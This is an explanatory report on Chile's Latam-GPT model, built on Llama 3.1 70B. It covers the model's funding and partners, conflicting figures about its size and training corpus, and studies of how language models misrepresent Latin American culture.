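# Training data and cultural representation in Chile's Latam-GPT model

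## What Latam-GPT is and who built it

Latam-GPT is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is based on Llama 3.1 70B, a finished model by the American company Meta, with extra training on text from and about Latin America. Meta chose most of the text used across both rounds of training. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project, and its partners include universities, ministries, libraries and foundations across the region. CENIA presented the model on 10 February 2026 and released it for download on 1 June 2026.

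The motive for Latam-GPT was a gap in the training data of existing models. Models from other parts of the world contain Latin American material, but only in a fairly small proportion, CENIA's director Álvaro Soto said in AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026), a news agency report on the launch. The news agency AP described the model in February 2026 as a tool for building later applications, and Soto compares it to an engine around which others can design the car. CENIA does not present it as a rival to ChatGPT, and Alejandro Barros, a professor at the University of Chile, told AFP that on its budget it had "no chance" against the major models.

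### From Llama to Latam-GPT

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alexandra García, the project's head of data and partnerships, estimates in *ILIA 2025* (2025) that a token in Spanish averages about four characters. ILIA is an index of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean that CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, produces with CENIA. During training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token slightly more likely. The text used for training is called the corpus.

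A base model is an already trained model that someone else trains further. Continued pretraining trains it to predict the next token in new text, starting from its existing parameters rather than from random numbers. For Latam-GPT, the new text was LatamGPT Corpus 1.0, about 297 billion tokens. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, training the model on example requests paired with suitable answers so that it would answer a question instead of continuing the text. The model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, lists both stages but gives few details of either.

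Cost goes a long way to explain the choice of a base model, as Florez showed in *Latam GPT* (2026), a slide deck for a summit in Lima. Omar Florez, a Peruvian researcher, leads the project's pretraining team. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.26 × 10²³ operations,

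which Florez priced at about $360,000. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²³ operations and about $1.2 million. It would probably also have been a much weaker model than Llama, since Meta used about 15 trillion tokens. (Florez's running times, six days against 39 on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips, look optimistic. They only work out if every chip runs near its advertised maximum throughout.)

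By the same figures, CENIA supplied roughly 2% of Latam-GPT's training text (300 billion tokens compared with 15 trillion). Its effect on the model may be larger, because text that arrives late in training can have more influence than its volume suggests.

So "built in the region" is true of the people and the added data. CENIA and its partners collected and cleaned the new text, and CENIA's team ran the further training. But the base model is American, and so were some of the machines. CEPAL's case study says the first version was being trained "in Chile", but it also lists Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud servers in the United States, along with smaller computing centers in Santiago. It is unclear how the work was divided between them. Florez's slides call Latam-GPT the first foundational model trained in Latin America, which is hard to reconcile with either the American servers or the Llama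 base.

"Open weights" describes Latam-GPT more exactly than "open source", the term used in many accounts, including *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026), a notice on a European Commission portal. Anyone can download the model's weights, or parameters, subject to Meta's Llama licence. Running the model takes several high-end chips, because the weights alone take up about 140 GB of graphics memory. Releasing the weights does not release the text used to train the model. In the model card, the team promised the corpus, a data catalogue and a technical report "soon". In July 2026, LatamGPT's page on Hugging Face listed two models, the main one and a small text classifier, and no corpus. Nothing since then indicates that any of the three has been published.

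### Who took part and who paid

CENIA works on research, technology transfer and public outreach, as Soto explained in December 2025 in TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA*. Its best-known product apart from Latam-GPT is probably the ILIA index. The October 2026 edition ranked Chile first of 20 countries, with 71.4 points, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). The fullest account of how Latam-GPT began is a case study in the index's 2025 edition, so it is partly CENIA's account of its own work.

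By that account, the team went "door to door" for data, beginning with organizations it already knew. The first to join were Datysoc, a data and society laboratory in Uruguay; Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina; three Mexican public research centers (INAOE, INFOTEC and CentroGEO); and the council of rectors of Chile's universities. Datysoc later advised on copyright. The Data Observatory, a Chilean foundation, processed more than a billion documents and helped design the systems that cleaned and sorted them. Within CENIA, Marcelo Mendoza led the work on test questions and Gabriela Arriagada led the ethics group.

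Governments came in through Chile's science ministry. Minciencia, as the ministry is known, listed seven agreements in its report on the 2022–2026 government:

- Brazil, April 2025
- Dominican Republic, October 2025
- Peru, November 2025
- Mexico, December 2025 (a letter of intent only)
- Costa Rica, December 2025
- Panama, February 2026
- Colombia, February 2026 (with the date still marked as "possible")

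The usual figure for the budget is $550,000. Euronews (2026) reported that it came mainly from CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, and that CENIA added its own resources. The only CAF contribution documented in detail is $250,000, which the bank provided under an April 2025 agreement with the ministry and CENIA in return for the first version of the model and three reports. If the $550,000 did come mainly from CAF, the bank must have paid something beyond that agreement.

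CEPAL's case study gives a much larger total, close to $3 million, and reverses the shares, with most of the money coming from CENIA itself and the rest from CAF and others. Neither total comes with a breakdown. It is plausible, though only a guess, that the $550,000 covers the direct costs of the first version, since Florez's $360,000 for computing would fit within it, while the $3 million also includes salaries and other institutional costs. AWS supplied cloud servers and technical help, but it is unclear how much of this CENIA paid for.

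CENIA plans to train later versions on a new supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá, in Chile's far north. AP put its cost at about $4.5 million and Euronews at close to $5 million, at least eight times the model's headline budget. The ministry's specification lists 96 H200 chips, fewer than the 128 in Florez's calculation but enough for another, slower round of continued pretraining.

### From the first proposal to the Microsoft agreement

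Accounts differ on when the project started. AP dates it to January 2023 and CEPAL to October 2023, while the ministry records only that CENIA submitted a technical proposal that year. The project became widely known in February 2025, around the AI Action Summit in Paris, and the expected launch date then kept moving back. *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* (Valverde, 2025) gave June 2025. By mid-2025 the target was September, according to the Reuters story relayed in *Latin American AI model Latam-GPT to launch in September*. CEPAL's case study later gave the end of 2025 for a preliminary version.

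The presentation finally took place on 10 February 2026 in the studios of Chile's public broadcaster, TVN. The local outlet TVR described a ceremony that opened with a text by the Chilean poet Gabriela Mistral. President Gabriel Boric told the audience that the region was now at the table and not on the menu. What nobody outside the project could do that day was download the model. AP reported that the first version would follow later in February. It took until June. (An article of 11 February, Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT*, put the release in September 2026, which looks like a leftover from the 2025 plan.)

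In March 2026, between the ceremony and the release, UNESCO and CENIA reached an agreement on AI in education. Under the agreement, Latam-GPT is to support education ministries and a new UNESCO observatory, fundsforNGOs (2026) reported.

The hosting company Featherless dates the upload of the model's files to 29 May on its page *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026). The public release followed on 1 June, without test results or a technical report. Rather than wait for CENIA's results, the language-model researcher vgaraujov ran an independent evaluation, described in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*.

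The latest development is a two-year memorandum of understanding between CENIA and Microsoft, which TeleSemana (2026) reported on 30 October 2026. In the first phase, Microsoft contributes $250,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service, usable until February 2027. CENIA will use them to run the model, which already operates on Azure, and to develop it further. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab will help draw up the technical plan, and the two sides intend to prepare case studies in education, health and public services. The memorandum does not settle the terms on which third parties may reuse the model. For now, Latam-GPT depends on American companies for its base model and the servers it runs on.

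### Figures that changed between accounts

The released Latam-GPT model has 70 billion parameters, though published figures vary. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, which predates the release, gave around 50 billion. The science ministry recorded that CENIA had considered sizes from 50 to 70 billion and had built trial versions with 8 and 70 billion. The ministry also names Llama 3.3 as the starting point, but the model card, which describes the model people can download, lists Llama 3.1. In the launch week, Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026) mistakenly gave "70000 parameters", and Latin America Reports gave "70 billion words" of training text, which seems to confuse parameters with data.

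The number of partner institutions is harder to establish, because it grew as more joined and journalists kept repeating old totals. Buenos Aires Times' *LatAmGPT* (2025) reported more than 30 institutions and more than 60 experts in February 2025, and a newsletter item in *Microsoft's first MAI foundation models* reported 33 institutions later that year. A full year after the Buenos Aires Times article, Marca Chile (2026), the country's official branding site, still gave 30 institutions and 60 specialists. In the same week, bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) reported more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists.

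| Date | Source | Institutions | Countries | What the country figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Buenos Aires Times | over 30 | 10 | Countries of supporters, including Spain and the US |
| Late 2025 | CEPAL | over 40 | 12 | Homes of signed partners, ten in Latin America |
| Early 2026 | Minciencia | over 50 | 15 | Homes of partner institutions |
| February 2026 | AP | 30 | none given | Seven partner countries named as examples |
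| February 2026 | bne IntelliNews | over 60 | 8 | Homes of institutions and specialists |
| June 2026 | Hugging Face (model card) | over 75 | 20 | Countries that the data covers |
| October 2026 | TeleSemana | about 60 | 15 | Homes of partner institutions |

The drop from over 75 institutions in June to about 60 in October probably does not mean that partners left. The ministry counts 41 formal agreements, 30 partnerships still under negotiation and 7 inactive ones, 78 in total, so the model card's "more than 75" may include institutions that had not signed or were no longer active. It is also possible that most of the pending partners had signed by June and that the October figure is old. The best-documented count of institutions with a signed agreement is 41, from early 2026.

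The figure of eight countries may come from other outlets mistaking a list of examples in AFP's launch report for a total. The report named eight countries, from Argentina to Uruguay, after the word "including". Latam-GPT now has partner institutions in 15 countries.

The training data is about twenty places, from Argentina to Venezuela and including Puerto Rico. If partners come from only 15 countries, at least five of the twenty have no partner institution, and the text about them had to come from somewhere else.

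## How existing models misrepresent Latin America

The people behind Latam-GPT usually describe the problem as bias. Chile's science minister, Aldo Valle, complained of depictions of Latin America always "looking the same", AFP reported on launch day, under a headline about "US-centric bias". That phrase covers three problems, and a new corpus could help with one of them while leaving another untouched:

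- Low coverage: the training data contains little text about or from a place, people or language.
- Weak cultural knowledge: the model often gets questions about a culture wrong.
- Stereotyped portrayal: the model depicts a people or place in a clichéd or uniform way.

President Boric gave an example of low coverage at the launch. He compared the wealth of information about the siege of Calais with how little there is about the siege of Chillán, from Chile's war of independence, as de Santos reported in *What is Latam-GPT* (2026). (Calais is in France and its besiegers were English, so even this example has little to do with the United States.)

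The best-known example of weak knowledge involves sopaipillas, which in Chile are fried discs of pumpkin dough, usually served with mustard, chili sauce or syrup. When Alexandra García of CENIA asked a chatbot how people eat them in Chile, it described fried bread and honey, according to The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America*. People in New Mexico eat sopapillas roughly that way, so the model may have confused two foods with nearly the same name.

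CENIA's engineers had a similar experience when they asked ChatGPT for recent Chilean books. It listed little besides Pablo Neruda, who died in 1973, and some of the titles did not exist. By mid-2025 the same question also brought up Gabriela Mistral and José Donoso, as Context reported in *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*. The answer was more varied but still a poor one for a question about recent books, since both of those writers are also long dead.

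The standard example of stereotyped portrayal is ChatGPT's depiction of a typical Chilean man wearing a poncho in front of the Andes. It comes from AFP's launch report, published in Dawn as *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026). Some Chileans do wear ponchos, but the scene presents them as representative of all Chileans. The example seems to have been a generated picture, in which case Latam-GPT cannot correct it, because the model only produces text. Florez lists a version that handles images as future work.

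A model that knows more about different cultures does not necessarily portray them better. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, describe an experiment in which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues gave Google's Gemini access to web search. Gemini then answered questions about different cultures slightly more accurately, but it also chose stereotyped answers more often on tests designed to catch them.

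The number of questions about a country can also be a misleading measure of how well a test covers it. SimpleQA, a factual test from OpenAI, has 4,326 questions, of which 128 are about Colombia. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found in *Whose Facts Count?* that 117 of the 128 ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and traced all 117 to a single contributor. A model could memorize every founding date and know nothing about Colombian food or music. Training data could have the same defect, since a large stock of municipal records would raise Colombia's share of a corpus without adding much about life there.

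### Why local words are hard to learn

Florez's explanation for weak knowledge starts from Zipf's law, a regularity in how often words occur. If one ranks the words of a large text from most to least common, the frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank:

f(r) ≈ f(1) / r

Here r is a word's rank and f(1) is the frequency of the most common word. In an idealized corpus of a billion words with a million distinct ones, the most common word would occur about 70 million times, the thousandth about 70,000 times and the hundred-thousandth about 700 times. Real text departs from this curve, especially among the rarest words, but a few words always account for most of the text and most words rarely occur.

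Each occurrence of a word in training changes the model's parameters only slightly. A word like "de" gets tens of millions of these changes, while a word like "sopaipilla" gets perhaps a few hundred. Facts appear even less often than the words used to state them. To learn that Chileans make sopaipillas with pumpkin, a model needs text that mentions both together, but many occurrences of "sopaipilla" will be in menus, lists or passages about a different dish with the same name.

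When a model's association with the right answer is weak, it tends to produce a related answer with a stronger association. That is probably why the errors in García's and the engineers' examples look foreign or old-fashioned rather than random. The models associate fried bread with honey and Chilean books with Neruda.

Florez applies the argument to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Latin American names, entities and dialect terms are very rare in it, so models have few examples to learn from. Florez concludes that models' knowledge of the region will stay limited unless someone deliberately rebalances the data, and proposes doing so through focused collection and synthetic data (text written by a model).

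The argument seems right but incomplete. Zipf's law explains why models learn rare words badly, but not why Latin American words are the rare ones. Every corpus has a long tail of rare words, but in one made entirely from Chilean websites, "sopaipilla" would rank much higher and the names of English villages would be near the bottom. Which words are rare depends on who writes the web and which pages developers keep.

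### The 4% and 2% figures

One estimate of low coverage puts Spanish at about 4% of training data and Portuguese at about 2%, but the source of these figures is unclear. They resemble the shares of Spanish and Portuguese pages in Common Crawl, so they may have begun as statistics about the web.

If these proportions come from the crawl, they do not describe any particular model's training data, because developers change them by filtering the crawl, removing duplicates, and adding books and code.

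Even an accurate figure for the share of Spanish in a model's training data would be a poor measure of how much of that data is about Latin America, because it would include text from Spain and leave out English writing about the region. Context reported that much of the data about Latin America comes from Spain or is translated from English. A small share can also be a large amount of text. If Spanish made up 4% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama, that would be 600 billion tokens, about twice the size of LatamGPT Corpus 1.0. On those numbers, Llama would already have had plenty of Spanish, so the case for the new corpus has to depend on what its text is about.

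Text in Indigenous languages, by contrast, is severely scarce. The Inter-American Development Bank's *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas* gave five AI systems scores out of 10 in each language, with Spanish set at 10 as the reference. They averaged 3.72 in Quechua, 3.42 in Nahuatl, 2.77 in Guaraní, 2.53 in Aymara and 1.25 in K'iche', a Mayan language. They averaged 8.58 in Catalan, which by the bank's account has fewer speakers than Quechua, so the number of speakers clearly doesn't determine the score. The amount of text online is a likelier explanation, and adding more Spanish text would do little to help K'iche' speakers.

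### How LatamQA measures cultural knowledge

Anecdotes about recipes don't show how often models go wrong. General tests don't help much either: only 1.6% of the culturally relevant content in Global-MMLU, a widely used multilingual test, concerns Latin America. That figure comes from Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, who built a larger test called LatamQA. They work mainly at Chilean universities and the French research institute Inria, though two of the nine also list CENIA as an affiliation. (Latam-GPT's own team has made two other question sets, CHOCLO and Trueque.)

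LatamQA starts from Wikipedia's category pages, such as "Cultura de Chile". A program followed the links from each page down through five levels of subcategories. A sociologist then reviewed the main subcategories and removed irrelevant ones, such as lists of a school's alumni, which left 154,000 articles.

Many of those articles still had little to do with culture. The team labelled 500 of them by hand as culturally relevant, descriptive (such as a list of the songs on an album) or irrelevant, and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. When the classifier marked an article as relevant, it was right 87.5% of the time.

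OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then wrote questions and answers from the articles, using instructions that a sociologist had picked from five versions, each with a different definition of culture. The same model wrote three plausible wrong answers for each question, so random guessing would score about 25%. One question is about which day of the month people in Argentina and Uruguay eat ñoquis (the 29th), and another is about the role of the *machi*, a healer, in Mapuche culture. Two experts rated 100 of the questions and rejected two, and a check of 100 answers found none that the model had made up.

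The finished set has between 23,000 and 26,000 questions, depending on the published count, and covers 20 countries and territories. Coverage is uneven here too. Brazil has 6,075 articles in Portuguese and Mexico 4,893, while Honduras has 180, so an overall score is a poor measure of how well a model answers questions about Honduras.

These are the percentages of correct answers when the questions were in Portuguese for Brazil and in Spanish for the rest. The last column is Spain's score minus Latin America's, in percentage points:

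| Model | Brazil | Latin America (Spanish) | Spain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 65.9 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-small | 77.0 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.1 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 6.5 |
| Mistral-medium | 82.6 | 83.9 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-430B | 70.8 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 7.9 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 69.6 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-large | 84.3 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 2.2 |
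| PatagonIA | 81.5 | 82.0 | 86.9 | 4.9 |

Every model did worst on Brazil. Karmim and colleagues also write that all the models do better in a culture's own language than in English. Their results support this for Spanish-speaking Latin America, but not everywhere. On Spain, for example, Llama 3.1-8B scored 80.5% in English and 76.0% in Spanish.

PatagonIA, which specializes in Chilean Spanish, is the only regional model with results. It scored half a point higher than GPT-4.1-mini on Latin America but about two points lower than Mistral-medium, so regional specialization does not guarantee a higher score.

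The March 2026 version also has a row for Latam-GPT, but it is empty, with a note that results would follow from the official release. Showing what the regional data achieved would also require a score for the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, but the only Llama in the comparison is much smaller.

### A bias toward Spain

All nine models answered questions about Spain more accurately than questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. GPT-4.1-mini got 12.0% of the questions about Spain wrong and 18.5% of those about Latin America. This gap favors Spain, so the term "US-centric" does not describe it.

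The gap persists when the questions are in English, so dialect does not explain it. Mistral-large's gap grows in English, from 2.2 points to 4.6. The nationality of the developers doesn't explain the gap either. The models with the widest gaps, Qwen and Kimi, are Chinese, and the model with the narrowest gap is from Mistral, a French company.

A more serious worry is that the questions about Spain may be easier. Because Spain had so many articles, the program went down only three levels of subcategories instead of five. Articles in the higher levels are probably about better-known things, which would raise Spain's scores. Spain's set also has a larger share of articles on food and drink. It is hard to tell how much of the gap these differences explain, but probably not all of it, because models also did better on Spain than on Mexico on BLEnD, a separate test of everyday knowledge.

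Size seems to help. Mistral's large model scores 6.9 points higher on Latin America than its small one, and its gap with Spain is 2.2 points rather than 5.8. That fits the long-tail argument, since larger models generally retain more rare facts. It also suggests that general-purpose models may close much of the gap just by growing, which would weaken the case for Latam-GPT. Some of this may already have happened, since the models compared are well behind today's best. But size is not the only factor, because Qwen3-430B and Kimi-K2-thinking are very large and did worse than Mistral-small.

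LatamQA has two other limits. It contains no questions about the United States, so it cannot show how much better models know that country. They probably do know it better, since Kerche and colleagues cite research in which models mentioned people, places and products from the United States more than from any other country, even when the user wrote in a language other than English. The questions also all come from Wikipedia, which most developers train on, so the scores are likely to overstate what every model knows. Models may know much less about anything Wikipedia doesn't cover.

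The result means that a corpus needs more than additional Spanish text, because text from Spain would improve a model's Spanish while leaving the gap the same or widening it. This could affect Latam-GPT, since Context reported that the model's material came from libraries and universities in Latin America and Spain.

### Tone and stereotypes

How a model portrays Latin America is harder to measure than what it knows about the region, because there is no answer key. Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025) tried to measure it in *Advancing Equitable AI* by comparing models with people. They collected 535 questions from 13 Latin American forums on Reddit and chose 54, on subjects such as colonization and corruption. Twelve Latin Americans, nine men and three women, each answered some of the questions. Six models (ChatGPT, Grok, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and BLOOM-7B) answered all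 54, apart from a few failures.

The clearest difference was in tone. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the median human answer scored −0.85 in one set of responses and −0.96 in the other. ChatGPT's median was 0.998, and Llama-2 and Mistral scored almost as high. Grok (−0.76) and Zephyr (−0.67) were much closer to the human medians. ChatGPT also used Latin American keywords several times as often as the respondents did, which Mora-Reyes and colleagues interpreted as a sign of superficial knowledge.

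They combined these measures into a "cultural expressiveness" score:

CE = 0.3 × keyword frequency + 0.3 × (1 − difference in tone) + 0.4 × similarity in meaning

Zephyr scored highest at 0.62, followed by Grok at 0.58, and the other four models scored between 0.45 and 0.49. Further training on the 54 questions and the human answers raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.49 to 0.70.

This score deserves less weight than the comparison of tone. It rises with the same keyword use that the study calls superficial. The published components for the retrained Mistral also give about 0.39 in this formula, well short of 0.70, so the formula must leave out some rescaling. Since the training used the test's own questions and answers, the improvement may be largely memorization. The comparison of tone used a very small sample, but its finding is plausible: some models sound upbeat about subjects on which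 Latin Americans are scathing.

Stereotypes can also affect decisions. Kerche and colleagues describe an experiment by Salinas and others, who asked GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-65B to suggest jobs and salaries for someone laid off in the United States, and varied the person's nationality. The models suggested lower-paying jobs for Mexicans and gave them the lowest median salaries of 20 nationalities. Both models are now very old, but the experiment shows that stereotypes can affect more than cultural imagery such as ponchos. Even a model that knows a great deal about Mexico can make biased suggestions like these.

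Representation also varies within countries. A study that compared how models perform in Chile and the United States found notable differences in how they represent women, older adults, religious people and people with less education, according to El Mostrador's *Sesgos en la inteligencia artificial* (2026). A corpus could contain a lot of Chilean text and still represent these groups badly if other people wrote most of it.

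### Where models get their news

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which adds a source of bias outside the training data. Kerche and colleagues measured this bias using 1,901 news events from nine Latin American countries, all from April and May 2025, after the models' training data ended. They turned each event into a question and sent it to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four language models with web search (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar). They varied the language of the question and the user's location, for a total of 49,207 requests.

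For searches made from a user's own country in its main language, only 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The share was even lower for the language models, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 (Perplexity). Domestic outlets averaged more than half of those returned across the systems only in Brazil and Argentina. The domestic share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain, such as .br.

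The study also measured how much the systems relied on the same outlets again and again. Suppose one picks an outlet at random from each of two answers. If C is the chance that they match, the effective number of outlets is

N = 1 / C

so a 1 in 100 chance of a match means the system behaves as if it drew evenly on 100 outlets. On this measure the results were mixed for questions in local languages: Grok drew on more outlets than the search engines did, while GPT-4o mini and Perplexity drew on fewer. For English questions about a single country's events, all four models drew on fewer.

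The comparison is not exact, because Kerche and colleagues counted the first ten results from each search engine and every page a model retrieved, except for GPT-4o mini, where they could see only the sources it cited. The models are also old and mostly small, and current ones may search differently. Newer models will probably still depend on search engines, though, and further training on regional text does not change which pages a search engine returns, so an assistant built on Latam-GPT would start from the same 41.3%.

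## What the corpus contains

News coverage of the launch described Latam-GPT's training data as "millions of data points". The term is unclear, but it probably refers to documents, which Context put at nearly 3 million in mid-2025. Each token could also count as a data point, since a model predicts every token in its training text, but "millions" would be far too low for the corpus's 297 billion tokens.

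Two other measures are more useful. CENIA gathered more than 8 terabytes of text, by CEPAL's account, and trained the model on about 297 billion tokens, according to the LatamGPT Team's model card. These numbers can't describe the same body of text. At Alexandra García's four characters per token, and about one byte per character (accented letters take two), the corpus comes to

297 × 10⁹ tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.2 terabytes,

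which is about 15% of 8 terabytes. A better estimate of token length wouldn't close the gap. For 297 billion tokens to fill 8 terabytes, the average token would need about 27 characters, more than almost any Spanish word has. So if the 8 terabytes were plain text, CENIA left most of it out of training.

García's conversion implies about 615,000 characters for a 300-page book, so the text that remained in LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 is equivalent to roughly 1.9 million such books.

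### What happened to the rest of the 8 terabytes

CENIA has not explained the difference. One possibility is that the 8 terabytes included raw files, such as PDFs and scanned pages, which take up much more space than the words on them. Dividing 8 terabytes by Context's 3 million documents gives 2.7 megabytes each, which is normal for a PDF but more than four times the plain text of a 300-page book. However, the case study calls the material "plain text", and CEPAL's Spanish original has "texto plano", so a translator did not introduce the phrase. The writer may have used it loosely.

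More likely, most of the 8 terabytes came from the web. The case study attributes all of it to partnerships with institutions, but a few paragraphs later puts partner data at just over 900 gigabytes, which was still nine times the original goal of 100 gigabytes. García separately put partner data at about 200 billion tokens, which at four bytes each is 800 gigabytes, close to the case study's figure. The remaining 7 terabytes or so would then be web text.

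This doesn't settle everything, because García also gave a total of 4.5 trillion tokens, including web and "collaborative" data. As plain text, that would be 18 terabytes, more than twice the 8 that the same case study reports. The Spanish has "4,5 billones", and a *billón* is a million million, so this isn't a translation error. Perhaps 8 terabytes was an old figure. Context reported it in mid-2025 and Brookings was still using it that November, while the collection was presumably growing.

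| Amount reported | Source | What it covers | Approximate size as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion tokens | Context | First version, as of mid-2025 | 0.3 TB |
| 200 billion tokens | CEPAL | Data from partners | 0.8 TB |
| Over 900 GB | CEPAL | Data from partners | 0.9 TB |
| 297 billion tokens | Model card | LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 | 1.2 TB |
| Over 8 TB | CEPAL, Context, Brookings | Text gathered | 8 TB |
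| 4.5 trillion tokens | CEPAL | Partner, web and collaborative data | 18 TB |

Filtering and removing duplicates must account for some of the reduction, but according to the case study, the team also had a target of about 300 billion tokens for version 1.0, roughly the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3. The final corpus was almost exactly that size, about 6.6% of the 4.5 trillion tokens available. Cost was probably one reason for stopping there, because computing costs rise in proportion to the number of tokens. At Florez's prices, one pass through all 4.5 trillion would have cost about $5.4 million instead of $360,000.

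The contents of the corpus therefore depend at least as much on what the team selected as on what it collected. A library could have given the team its whole collection and still have very little text in the final 297 billion tokens.

A few other published sizes are easier to explain. Context's 70 billion tokens may describe an early stage of the collection, or may be a mix-up with the model's 70 billion parameters. The "roughly 230 billion words" in vgaraujov's evaluation looks like a conversion from tokens, at about 1.3 tokens per word. TeleSemana's October 2026 report on the Microsoft agreement gave more than 300 billion tokens, which is probably 297 billion rounded up. Intelligent CIO LATAM, a trade magazine, gave the corpus size as 50 trillion. That is more than ten times García's total in tokens, and my best guess is that it came from the 50 billion parameters once planned for the model.

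### How much came from partners

If all 200 billion tokens of partner data went into the corpus, they would make up about two thirds of it. The true share could be lower, because filtering usually removes some text, or higher, because more institutions joined after García gave the 200 billion figure. Based on the 2025 numbers, at least 97 billion tokens came from the web or other sources, unless the team used some partner text more than once.

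Partner text is more likely than web text to be new to the model. Florez told CEPAL that much of the information is not on the public web, so other language models have not learned from it. In his slides, he makes a similar point about universities, national libraries and congresses, many of which web crawlers (programs that copy pages automatically) had not yet reached. Meta trained Llama on a very large amount of web text, which may already include many of the same pages. Training on them again can still help, since repetition strengthens weak associations, but it adds fewer new facts.

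Florez divides the training text differently, into a "general blend" of 240 billion tokens and a later "high quality / QA blend" of 60 billion. These labels describe the order of training and the kind of text, but don't show which part came from partners.

### How many documents it holds

Context's figure of nearly 3 million documents cannot describe the finished corpus. Dividing the tokens by the documents gives

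297 × 10⁹ / (3 × 10⁶) = 99,000 tokens per document,

or about 190 pages by García's measure. Some books and theses are that long. But Context's list of materials also includes Wikipedia entries, most of which run to a few pages at most, and an average of 190 pages would leave little room for them.

The same 3 million documents fit Context's own total of 70 billion tokens much better. They would average about 23,000 tokens, or 45 pages, which is believable for a mix of books, academic work and shorter texts. So 3 million was probably the document count for an earlier collection, made up largely of material from institutions.

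At the other extreme, the Data Observatory processed more than a billion documents. If all of them were in the corpus, they would average fewer than 300 tokens, a little over half a page, so the team must have discarded a large share or most were very short. Spread over a billion documents, 8 terabytes is about 8 kilobytes each, or four pages. That is a reasonable length for a long web page, which is another reason to think most of what CENIA gathered came from the web.

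Latam-GPT's Hugging Face page includes *red_pajama_es_hq*, a dataset with 129 million rows of Spanish text, more than 40 times Context's document count. Each row has an academic quality score, which ranges from 2.5 to 5 according to the dataset's description. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per row, the dataset would contain 129 billion tokens, over 40% of the size of Corpus 1.0. CENIA has not confirmed that the corpus includes this dataset. If it does, even in part, the corpus probably has tens of millions of documents or more.

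### Courts, libraries and universities

Brookings gave the most specific examples of regional material: court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Context also listed books and Wikipedia entries. AFP's report on the launch, which SpaceDaily carried, named only types of contributor: universities, foundations, libraries, government bodies and civil society organizations.

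It is less certain that newsrooms contributed to the corpus. According to CEPAL's case study, the team aimed to bring together regional knowledge scattered across sources that include media outlets and parliamentary records. This shows that CENIA wanted news text, but not that any newspaper supplied its archive.

It is also hard to tell which institutions contributed which texts. The case study names the first organizations to join, and Intelligent CIO LATAM adds the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, but neither specifies what each one contributed. Joining the project did not necessarily mean giving it text. Patricia Díaz, who heads Datysoc, described Datysoc's main role as making contacts and giving advice. In Peru, Florez presented the project to Congress's science and technology commission in 2025 to obtain data from the country's institutions, but the outcome is unclear.

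A model would learn quite different things from these kinds of text. A textbook states and explains facts, so it is close to ideal for learning what a festival is or who fought in a war. A court decision contains local place names, legal terms and sometimes a detailed account of a quarrel between neighbors, but it rarely explains customs that everyone involved already knows. Peru's contribution could be very valuable if "library records" means digitized books. The term could also mean catalogue entries, which would be mostly titles, names and dates, and would show a model that a book exists but not what is in it.

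Institutional writing is also formal. Judges, civil servants and academics probably wrote much of the partner text, so slang and everyday speech would have to come mainly from other sources. So would writing by people with little formal education, who are more likely to be described in such documents than to write them. Web text may fill some of these gaps, though a filter that favors academic quality would tend to remove informal writing.

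### Subjects

The model card lists the subjects that the regional data covers:

- Indigenous peoples, dialects and languages, and mythology
- food and gastronomy, celebrations and festivities, and sports and recreation
- historical events, important figures and politics
- places and geography, and flora and fauna
- arts, humanities and social sciences, and communication and media
- economics and finance, education, hard sciences, and medicine and health

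The card doesn't show how much text covers each subject, so the corpus could be mostly about food and festivals or mostly about medicine. According to CEPAL, CENIA's data team sorts text by place of origin and subject, so CENIA should be able to supply the amounts. The promised data catalogue would be the natural place to publish them.

The list omits law and religion, which is odd because court decisions are among the few materials that anyone has described, and religion shapes much of the region's calendar. Texts on these subjects may well be in the corpus under other headings, such as politics or celebrations.

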